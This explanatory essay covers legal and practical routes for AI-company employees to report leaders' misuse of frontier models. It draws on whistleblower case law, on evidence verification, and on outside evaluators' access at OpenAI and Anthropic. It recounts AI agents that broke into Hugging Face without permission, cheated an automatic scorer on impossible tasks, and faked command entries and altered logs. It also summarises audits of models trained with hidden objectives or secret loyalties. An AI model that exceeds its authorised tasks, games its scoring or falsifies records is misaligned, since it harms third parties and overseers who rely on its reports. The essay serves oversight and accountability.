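An employee who gives a trade secret to a reporter has no immunity, even if the story exposes a crime. Independent evaluators such as METR are not officials and are usually not lawyers, but the statute lets a disclosure reach an official "indirectly", so an employee could argue that an evaluator was only passing the information on in confidence. No court is known to have accepted that argument, and the argument would be weak if the evaluator kept the secrets for its own research.

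The immunity also doesn't excuse unlawful access to material. An engineer who reads a log with their own login is in a much better legal position than one who uses a colleague's password. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person allowed to look up information in a database doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by doing so for a forbidden purpose. But California's computer-crime law forbids knowingly copying data without permission, and a company could argue that it gave permission only for ordinary work.

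The immunity also does not protect the employee's job. That protection has to come from the laws against retaliation. California's section 1102.5 exempts action that employers take against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a company could say that it dismissed an engineer for revealing a secret and not for reporting a crime. If courts read this exemption broadly, it could defeat much of the section's purpose in the AI industry, where so much evidence is secret.

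### Two cases about copied documents

A company can sue over copied documents without relying on trade secret law, by claiming that the employee broke a confidentiality agreement or committed conversion, which means wrongfully taking or keeping someone else's property. The immunity expressly covers only liability under trade secret law for disclosing a secret, not for the copying that comes first.

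A claim of conversion, the wrongful control of another's property, decided the early outcome of *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurer Unum. In September 2016, the company's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how it handled insurance claims. Over the next eight days, cameras filmed him carrying boxes and shopping bags out of the office, twice outside his working hours. He gave the documents to his lawyer, who told Unum that they might be evidence of misconduct and that Loftus had secured them so that they wouldn't be destroyed.

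Unum sued, and Loftus claimed the new immunity. Judge Timothy Hillman refused to dismiss the trade secret claims because Loftus had not filed a whistleblower lawsuit, and nobody had yet established what he had taken, whether he had given all of it to his lawyer, or what else he might do with it. The judge then granted an injunction on the conversion claim alone. It required Loftus to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy every copy, and not share them with anyone else without the court's permission.

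Menell thinks the judge got this wrong, because an immunity that applies only after months of litigation doesn't spare the employee that litigation. He would make the company produce evidence of an improper purpose once an employee has sworn to a proper one. He also points out that the order presumably stopped Loftus from giving the documents to the government and let Unum find out what investigators might be looking for. His approach fits what Congress was trying to do. But a judge considering a request to dismiss must generally accept the company's allegations as true, so an employee whose purpose is in dispute may still have to keep litigating.

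Later employees have had mixed results. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) describes a woman who sued her employer, Lannett, for discrimination and gave her lawyers more than 22,000 pages of company documents. The judge dismissed Lannett's trade secret claim because the employee had given her lawyers the documents under a court order in an existing lawsuit. In another case, the company Argos alleged that much of what an employee took was unrelated to his report, and the court would not apply whistleblower immunity at that stage, according to Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update*.

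The most useful case for California employees involves Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego. In early 2015 he reported suspected wrongdoing to the SEC and to the bank's main federal regulator. He also emailed bank files to his personal account, printed some and saved others on a USB drive. He sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers for safekeeping. After he sued for retaliation, the bank countersued, claiming among other things that he had broken his confidentiality agreement.

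In *Erhart v. BofI Holding Inc* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California weighed the public interest in whistleblowing against the bank's legitimate interest in confidentiality. She held that the bank couldn't enforce its confidentiality agreement against Erhart, a former employee, for giving information to the SEC and the bank's regulator. The SEC's rule against impeding reports supported this holding. She left a jury to decide whether his copying of documents was justified, and Erhart would have to show that it was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. None of the whistleblower laws he had cited would protect a leak to the press.

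Her decision and the earlier cases she discussed suggest what a court will ask about copied documents:

- **Relevance.** Erhart said that each document he took related to a specific allegation, and many of them did appear to.
- **Quantity.** In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee copied almost 11 gigabytes of data after reading only the file names. The Ninth Circuit said that no exception for whistleblowers could cover this.
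- **How the employee obtained them.** Erhart said he had opened every document in the course of his work. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), an employee went through his supervisor's desk one evening, and the court called this a serious breach of trust.
- **How the employee kept them.** O'Day showed what he had found to a colleague. Erhart's mother had no use for the spreadsheet and didn't pass it on. Bashant thought a jury could excuse him for sending it to her if he reasonably feared that the bank would destroy the information.

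Erhart won, but it took a decade. A jury rejected all six of the bank's counterclaims in May 2022, according to *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022), and awarded him $1.5 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025). That decision sets no precedent and doesn't discuss the copied documents, so it doesn't change the law on copying.

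The bank also sued Erhart's mother and his former girlfriend, and its chief executive sued Erhart over documents containing the executive's private financial information. A jury awarded the chief executive $1,502, but the trial court added more than $1.3 million in attorney's fees (Oncidi, 2024, *Garrabrants v. Erhart*). An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2023 and sent the case back for a new trial. It held, among other things, that the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that Erhart needed to believe the documents might otherwise be lost or destroyed.

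### From a note to the model's weights

No court is known to have applied these rules to evidence from a frontier model's development. Daily Journal's *What confidential documents may a whistleblower take*, an undated guide for lawyers, calls the federal law on taking documents "murky at best". An employee's legal risk generally grows with the amount of material taken and its commercial value.

A dated note from memory carries the least risk. In the break-in case, the engineer could write down who gave the instruction, when, and which system recorded it. No file is copied or leaves the company, so the company has no grounds to reclaim property or object to copying. Secrets written down from memory are still secrets, but this note need not contain any. The note proves little by itself, and its main use is to help an investigator work out which records to demand.

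An internal message could prove much more. If the chief executive wrote "get into the regulator's mail server", the company could hardly claim that keeping the sentence secret has legitimate economic value. The confidentiality agreement would probably still cover the message, so the employee would rely on the public interest in reporting a crime. The employee's case would be stronger if the chief executive had sent them the message. An employee who found it by searching the chief executive's mailbox would be closer to O'Day. Messages to or from the company's lawyers may be legally privileged, and the immunity doesn't remove that privilege.

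How much of an access log the employee copies matters a lot. The lines covering the two days of the break-in are plainly relevant. A year of logs might include customers' private conversations, which would give the company a much stronger reason to enforce its agreement, as the social security numbers did for BofI. If the chief executive can delete the log, the engineer can also argue that copying a few lines was necessary to preserve them. A court accepted a similar argument in *Deltek* (2016), where an employee had sent only relevant documents to her home account because she feared colleagues would shred them.

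The hidden-loyalty case is legally harder because the best evidence is a training record, which is among the information the company most wants to protect. The employee also has to suspect a violation of law, which is easier once the leaders start offering the model to customers as an honest product. Handing over a few dozen examples in which training rewarded the model for favouring the leaders would be easier to justify than handing over the whole dataset, but the company could answer that the selection is misleading. The employee needs enough material to show a pattern, and nobody knows how much a court would consider reasonable.

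Copying the model's weights would be very hard to defend. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill about 1,000 gigabytes, roughly 90 times what Cafasso took. The weights are the company's most valuable secret, and anyone who stole the employee's copy could run the model without safeguards. The immunity might cover giving the weights to an official in confidence, but not any unauthorised access needed to copy them. The copying would also be hard to justify as reasonably necessary, because the employee could instead tell a prosecutor which version of the model to seek.

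### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to independent evaluators, so staff who talk to them depend on the company's permission. The limits of that permission can be unclear, as OpenAI's dispute with safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang showed. OpenAI dismissed the three at the start of October 2026. They had been worried about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder for humans to read, but had not accused OpenAI's leaders of misusing a model.

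According to the Wall Street Journal's account, republished in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote a proposal that summer asking AI companies not to pursue such designs. Balesni shared a link to it with colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, and later wrote a similar one. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sending it. Korbak was working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal.

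On 1 September, The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's newest model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, the company's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him, some of which were set to disappear. A week after checking the phones, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

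The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October, the three wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" (as quoted by Engadget) and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

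OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Its statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, also alleged a larger breach of trust without specifying it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

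Outsiders can't settle whether the researchers shared anything confidential, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is critical of the company, accepts that it could have legal and ethical reasons for keeping the evidence private. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve, because the full chats could have helped to show whether the researchers shared confidential information and, if so, what it was.

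The trade secret immunity would have given the researchers little help even if their account is entirely right, because neither Greenblatt nor METR was a government official and no law clearly prohibits a model that hides its reasoning. The researchers were relying on permission from OpenAI, and written permission that named the person, subject and channel would have left less room for dispute. In their letter, they asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

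Anthropic set a rule of this kind the same month, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access". The company said its employees should share information with METR, except for categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic engineer who suspected that a model had a hidden loyalty could probably discuss its strange behaviour with METR, but would need further permission to discuss an explanation that involved the model's design.

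## How can a recipient check an allegation without access to the model?

An engineer who shows a prosecutor three pages of logs from the break-in case is making three claims: that the pages are genuine, that the model entered the regulator's network, and that the chief executive told it to. Someone who has never seen the model can check much of the first two from outside the company, but checking the third usually requires people or records inside the company.

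### Is the document genuine?

Emails are often the easiest documents to authenticate. Most large mail systems add a cryptographic signature, called DKIM, to the messages they send. If anyone later changes the signed text, the signature no longer matches. A reporter can check the signature against a key that the sender's domain publishes, without alerting the company. The reporter needs the original file, because a printout or screenshot doesn't preserve the signature. Even the original may lack a signature if the email was sent between colleagues.

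A screenshot of a chat proves very little, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking one. A second copy from another person in the conversation is much better evidence, provided they didn't get it from the first person.

A log is usually text, so a forger can type one. Some systems make this harder by giving each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing one line makes all the later codes wrong. But an administrator who controls the whole system can recalculate the codes. A copy that the chief executive's staff can't reach, for instance at a cloud provider, is therefore more useful than any feature of the log itself. An employee who lawfully holds a file can calculate a code from it and give that code to a lawyer. This would later show that the file hadn't changed since that day, but not that it was genuine to begin with.

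AI agents can falsify records too. During July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a way to appear to run one command while running another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports such false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing that work, describes the false entries as easily noticed tests. The agents also altered some logs of their actions, but the transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators did not see the agents alter the transcripts' source. A recipient in the break-in case should ask which record the others came from and whether the model could write to it.

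### Did the event happen?

The victim's records are the best place to start, because the accused doesn't control them. Lau and colleagues recount that Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and disclosed it before it knew who was responsible. Dubach reports that the timeline of the attack covers about 17,600 recovered agent actions. In the break-in case, the engineer's account would become much more believable if the regulator found an intrusion it had never announced, at the time the engineer gave.

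Finding no trace of an attack would be weaker evidence against the engineer's allegation, because a skilled intruder deletes traces and many organisations keep detailed network logs for only a few months. The victim's records also can't show whether the intruder was a model or a person, unless the attack was too fast or too varied for a human. To trace the attack to a particular model, investigators would have to match the victim's records with the AI company's.

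Computing records can help a recipient check an allegation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to check what a data centre has been doing, from logs built into AI chips to meters that record power use. An investigator could compare the work a company declares with the amount its chips could have done, and ask about the difference. These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they might reveal an undeclared frontier model. They would miss the copying of a mailbox, which uses far too little computing to notice, and might also miss a hidden loyalty added to a finished model. Baker and colleagues also expect that people could get around the chip-based methods until research has made substantial progress.

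A company's ordinary scheduling and billing records are more useful for small jobs. They might show that someone ran an unreleased model for six hours on the night of the intrusion. An administrator could relabel the job as a routine test, but would also have to change the bills and backups to match.

### Did the leader order it?

An access log records which account was used, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. The chief executive could claim that an assistant knew the password, or that a hacker stole it. Investigators can check which device the login came from and compare the time of the login with the building's door records and the chief executive's calendar. A login from the chief executive's laptop while the chief executive was alone in the office would be hard to attribute to someone else.

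The instruction to the model is even better evidence, but a careful executive might give the order aloud and have the engineer type it. The engineer can testify about that conversation, but has an obvious reason to blame someone more senior.

Other witnesses help only if they know the facts independently. Sutskever's memo about Altman was weak in this respect because it relied heavily on Murati. An investigator should interview witnesses separately and ask each one what they saw themselves. Baker and colleagues note that inconsistencies in interviews can expose a violation, but that this depends on how well accomplices can lie.

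The order is easiest to establish in the private-use case, since the board approved the arrangement and its minutes probably record this. In the hidden-loyalty case, the order may be the hardest part to establish, because training data that favours the leaders could have come from an employee who wanted to please them, or from a careless choice of examples.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much difference the quality of a log can make. All the numbers here are invented.

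Suppose that 1,000 employees accuse their chief executives of ordering a break-in, and that 50 of the accusations are true. The probability that an accusation is true before anyone looks at the evidence, called the prior, is 5%. Suppose also that a colleague would support 80% of the true accusations and, through malice or honest mistake, 20% of the false ones. Then 40 true accusations and 190 false ones would have a supporting witness, so such a witness raises the probability that an accusation is true from 5% to only 17%.

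An accusation may come with a log from a system that neither the accuser nor the accused controls. If such a log accompanies 60% of the 40 true accusations and 3% of the 190 false ones, that leaves 24 true accusations and about 6 false ones, and the probability that an accusation with a log is true rises to about 81%. If the log is a text file that anyone could have typed, it might accompany 20% of the false accusations. That would leave 24 true accusations and 38 false ones, and the probability would be about 39%.

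The same calculation is shorter with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 19, the testimony is four times likelier if the accusation is true, and the independent log is twenty times likelier:

1/19 × 4 × 20 = 80/19, or about 81%

The forgeable log is only three times likelier if the accusation is true:

1/19 × 4 × 3 = 12/19, or about 39%

Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the accusation is true and when it is false. If the witness also supplied the log, the testimony and the log aren't independent, because a witness who would lie might also forge a log. The result also depends heavily on the prior, which nobody knows for misuse by AI leaders. With a prior of 1%, the testimony and the independent log together would raise the probability that the accusation is true to only about 45%.

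How much certainty a recipient needs depends on what they plan to do. A 17% chance that the accusation is true is already a good reason for a director to have the logs copied, since copying them does little harm if the accusation is false. Dismissing the chief executive on a 39% chance would be reckless.

### Why testing the public model may miss the misuse

A recipient without inside access could test the version of the model that the company sells, but if it refuses to hack anything, this shows only that the public version has safeguards. The chief executive in the break-in case used an unreleased model without safeguards.

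Similarly, the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

Tests of the public model could mislead a recipient in the concealment case too. If the leaders suppressed a finding that the model helps with biological weapons, an outside laboratory might ask the public version the same questions and get refusals. The finding could still be true of the model without its safeguards, which is the version a thief would want.

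A hidden loyalty is meant to work after release, so the public model might well contain it, but a tester who doesn't know what triggers it could still miss it.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how well auditors can find a hidden objective when they know one exists. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to please reward models, the automated scorers that companies use in training, even when this made its answers worse for users.

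To do this, the researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained the model on made-up documents describing these biases, and then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited some of the others, which it had only read about. This suggested that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained the model to hide the goal when asked about it.

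Four teams who didn't know the goal then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data for suspicious documents, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer could, and did not find the goal.

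Four teams auditing one model are too few to establish a reliable success rate. The three successful teams also benefited from training documents that described the biases openly. Leaders who planted a loyalty could leave much less evidence in the data, or give auditors a cleaned copy. The teams also knew that something was hidden in the model, while an outside tester who hasn't been warned may not think to look. An engineer's suggestion to search the data for advice to officials would therefore help auditors, even if it proved nothing by itself.

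In a larger experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not reveal when asked, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent then audited the models with various sets of tools. It did best with tools that needed only the models' answers, especially those that generated many different prompts. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, but the agent may have used the internal tools badly, since tools that worked well on their own often didn't help it. The training method greatly affected how hard a model was to audit. Models trained on made-up documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour, and further training not to reveal the behaviour made the task harder still.

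Questioning a model therefore gives outsiders some chance of finding a loyalty to someone other than its users, but finding none is not good evidence that none exists. A recipient who can get the training data should do so.

### METR's and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack has received the most detailed outside investigation of any incident at a frontier company so far. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, work at its premises afterwards. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had said their data was incomplete, and they spent six days there in total.

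They received about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, so agents worked together to cheat. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

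The transcripts were also evidence about who had ordered the attack. Agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks, and joined anyway. A transcript from the break-in case could instead show that the intrusion was the assigned task. A prosecutor with a warrant for only one kind of record should probably choose the model's transcripts.

But OpenAI restricted the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the failure of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The investigators also couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

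OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100, and it withheld some quantities to protect its intellectual property. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the text. The excerpts were still valuable because OpenAI's own report contained essentially none, an omission that *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes.

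The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. According to comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one of these agents failed to make clear that a change submitted with stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had no specific evidence that it did this on purpose. In the hidden-loyalty case, though, the company's own model might have been trained to protect the accused, so it would be safer to use another company's model to read the records.

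Some commenters objected to calling the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse to invite the investigators again. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The critics describe the terms fairly, but the report did reveal embarrassing facts. OpenAI had relatively little reason to resist those findings, because nobody was accusing its executives of ordering the attack.

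### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees broader and less restricted access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can assess incidents and safety practices as well as models.

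METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but see less than METR does.

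When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it went through all five redactions and thought that publishing the hidden passages would not have helped the public much. This gives readers some idea of what they are missing, though they still have to trust METR.

OpenAI's pilot was much smaller. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. The pilot was more like METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year than the new arrangement there.

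### Can these evaluators investigate the people who let them in?

METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic's leaders agreed to it. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

The exceptions to METR's access could also protect an accused leader. They cover customer data and legally privileged communications, as well as details of a model's architecture. Leaders who copied a lawyer into their messages could claim that the messages were privileged. A court can reject such a claim if the client was using the lawyer's services to commit a crime, but METR can't ask a court to decide.

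An evaluator may also have trouble investigating quietly. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest that companies track which files an outside reviewer opens. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but a chief executive could also use it to find out that someone had started to read the executives' usage logs.

Much of what an embedded evaluator learns will come from conversations with staff. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, but others censor themselves. After OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. If that fear is widespread, better access to computers won't make up for what staff don't tell evaluators.

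These arrangements are still useful against some kinds of misuse. Evaluators who know what authorised tests look like might notice one that has no paperwork. Leaders would also find it awkward to end the evaluators' access suddenly, since METR could tell the public. Companies end such arrangements for ordinary reasons too, so this would not prove misconduct, but it would give directors and regulators a reason to ask questions.

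If the leaders are under investigation, someone else must control access to the model. The European Commission can compel an evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, but a special committee of the board could act sooner by hiring evaluators already working on site. No such arrangement appears in press accounts of METR's terms at Anthropic.

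## In what order should the warning go out, and can anyone act in time?

A board committee could hire evaluators who already work on site, but only if the warning reaches its members before the accused leaders delete the evidence, so the employee has to think about whom to tell first. The usual advice is to report inside the company, then to a regulator if that fails, and to the public only as a last resort. This works reasonably well for problems that leaders would want to fix, but it can fail badly when the leaders are causing the problem, and a model can do a lot of damage before anyone answers the first report.

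### How fast an intrusion can happen

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available guide to how quickly events might unfold. OpenAI's agents carried it out without permission, and nobody has accused the company's leaders of ordering it, so it is useful here only for its timing.

According to OpenAI, the agents first ran their own command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrative access across several clusters of machines. They kept taking data and passwords until 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

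Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July an alert about its own network led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored elsewhere. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. OpenAI's full report and the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research both came out on 26 August (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), 44 days after the attack ended.

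About 700 agents took part, so a chief executive using one agent might need longer. But the chief executive in the break-in case wants much less, perhaps a single mailbox, so the theft could easily be over before anyone at the company opens the employee's report.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings, and no accused executive was trying to slow its response to them. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced this to a cyberattack test and saw that the agents were leaving each other messages, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down a software store they were using, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the messages mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

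### How fast each recipient could act

No recipient is publicly known to have handled an accusation that leaders were misusing a frontier model, so several of these times are estimates.

| Recipient | Fastest lawful action | Usual or observed time |
|---|---|---|
| Company reporting line | Have the logs copied the same day (estimate) | OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report in two business days and give an update within 30 days; under SB 53, directors may wait three months |
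| Board of directors | Suspend the chief executive's access the same day | Days to weeks to reach agreement (estimate) |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Halt a release within days (estimate) | It has twice formally requested a delay; how long it took to decide is not public |
| Victim of a break-in | Disconnect its systems within hours (estimate) | Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it |
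| California's attorney general | Ask a court for an emergency order within days (estimate) | Sued OpenAI nearly four months after it disclosed the attack |
| European Commission | Demand documents within days (estimate) | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's attacks and got answers on 24 November |
| Government testing institute | Test a model it already has within days (estimate) | Unknown for an insider's report |
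| SEC | Ask a court for an emergency order within days (estimate) | Often years |
| Federal prosecutors | Get a search warrant in a day or two (estimate) | Weeks to months (estimate) |
| Civil court | Restrain a company the same day, before hearing from it | No court had publicly granted Florida's request for a halt after two months |
| Newspaper | Publish the same day | Weeks to check a difficult story (estimate); OpenAI dropped its exit terms six days after Vox's first article |
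| Congressional committee | Threaten a subpoena with a deadline the next day | Nvidia's chief executive agreed to testify eight days after the first approach; the Backpage inquiry took 15 months |

The fastest times apply only if the recipient already believes the employee and knows what to ask for. The observed times mostly come from cases where investigators had little or no help from an insider, so a precise warning could shorten them. Even so, few recipients are likely to do anything useful within three days unless someone has prepared them.

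### Why employees usually report inside the company first

Reporting internally first has three main advantages. The company can correct a mistake quickly. The accused can explain, which is only fair when a suspicious log might record an authorised test. And secrets stay inside the company. Going to a regulator before a newspaper also protects secrets, since officials can receive them in confidence.

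These are good reasons not to go to the press first, but much weaker reasons to tell management before a regulator when the leaders are the accused. Leaders who ordered a break-in won't correct it just because someone points it out. An investigator can also copy the logs first and still be fair to the leaders by hearing their side afterward, since copying logs doesn't punish anyone.

Supporters of internal channels often cite an SEC figure on whistleblower awards. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reports that three-quarters of award recipients first tried to address their concerns within their organisations. But according to the law firm Jackson Lewis's summary of the SEC's report for the 2021 financial year, about 60% of award recipients were current or former insiders, and over 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or knew that people in the company were already aware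 of the violations. That is about 45% of all recipients (0.60 × 0.75), and some of them may never have made an internal report. The SEC's report for 2019 gives a higher share, seven of eight recipients, but eight people are too few to show much.

Whatever the exact share, it doesn't show that internal reporting worked. These figures mostly cover employees whose companies did not fix the problem, because an employee whose company fixes it after an internal report usually has no reason to go to the SEC. Holland & Knight's *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022) notes that many of the insiders who won awards had reported internally several times before they gave up and went to the SEC.

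Suppose 1,000 employees report problems internally and their companies fix 900 of them. Thirty of the other 100 employees go to the SEC and win awards, as do ten insiders who never reported internally. The SEC would find that 75% of the insiders who won awards had reported internally first. If the companies had fixed only 100 of the problems and the same people had won awards, the figure would still be 75%. An employee therefore can't use it to judge whether an internal report is likely to succeed.

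Newer figures are not available. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, found that the SEC had published the internal-reporting share every year since 2014 and then dropped it from its 2022 report without explanation. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) doesn't give it either. According to that report, using an internal channel can increase an award, but the agency reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long. The agency wants early reports partly because evidence becomes harder to get.

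Most whistleblowing has also concerned slower wrongdoing. Among the cases Beri and Baker studied, ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years. A channel that takes three months to reach the directors might still stop a three-year fraud, but it is too slow to stop a break-in that takes a weekend.

### The order in the "Right to Warn" letter

The current and former AI employees who published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 proposed a different order. *Call on AI Companies* quotes their request that companies create a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that employees should use this process first once an adequate one existed, but wanted employees to be free to warn the public until then, or if the process failed.

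Under this proposal, the report could reach an outsider without first passing through the chief executive's staff. Of the three recipients, the board can act the same day, the regulator doesn't depend on the accused, and a technical organisation may understand the evidence better than either. Each would find the report harder to bury if the other two also had it.

But companies have not built such a process, and SB 53 requires only the internal part. For now, an employee who wants to follow the letter's sequence has to contact each recipient separately, and the law may protect only some of those contacts.

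### The break-in case over 72 hours

Suppose an engineer realises at 6 p.m. on a Friday that a model is inside a regulator's network on the chief executive's orders and is still copying emails. If the engineer uses the company's reporting line and Compliance takes two business days to acknowledge the report, the acknowledgement could arrive on Tuesday, after the 72 hours end at 6 p.m. on Monday. If the model worked as fast as the agents did at Hugging Face, it could have administrative access to the regulator's network by Saturday morning.

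The engineer would do better to call a lawyer on Friday evening and write down which system holds the logs, who gave the order and when. The lawyer could then call the FBI and ask it to warn the regulator by phone, since the chief executive may be reading the regulator's email. The regulator can disconnect its mail server without a court order or the company's cooperation, which could stop the theft sooner than any action against the company.

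By Saturday afternoon, the regulator might have found signs of the intrusion in its own records. Investigators could use that evidence to ask a judge for a warrant on Sunday or Monday. They could also order any cloud provider that stores the company's logs to preserve them.

The lawyer should decide when to contact an independent director based partly on where the logs are kept. If the company has the only copy, a director may be the one person who can have it saved over the weekend, so the lawyer should probably call on Saturday. If a cloud provider has another copy, the lawyer can wait until investigators have secured it, since a director who is friends with the chief executive might call them to ask what happened.

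By Monday evening, the engineer could reasonably hope that the regulator had shut the model out and that someone had saved the logs. The chief executive might still have access to the model and the emails it had already copied. So the recipients could probably act in time to limit the damage and prove the crime, but not to prevent the first theft.

### The hidden-loyalty case over six months

The usual order looks more practical when there is more time. Suppose that six months before a model's planned release, an engineer finds training examples that reward the model for favouring the company's leaders. The engineer could report internally, wait a month for an update and up to three months for the report to reach the directors, and still have time to contact a regulator.

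But the leaders might hear about the report within a week. They could delete the examples, move the loyalty to another part of training, and explain anything left over as a careless mistake. So the engineer's deadline is the day the leaders learn of the suspicion, which could be months before release.

The engineer would do better to spend the first week or two with a lawyer, choosing a small set of examples and working out which law the leaders may be breaking. The lawyer could then contact someone at board level who doesn't work for the chief executive and, if there is a suspected violation, California's attorney general. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee could ask for a full copy of the training data as part of an ordinary review. This would draw less attention to the engineer than a request about one set of examples.

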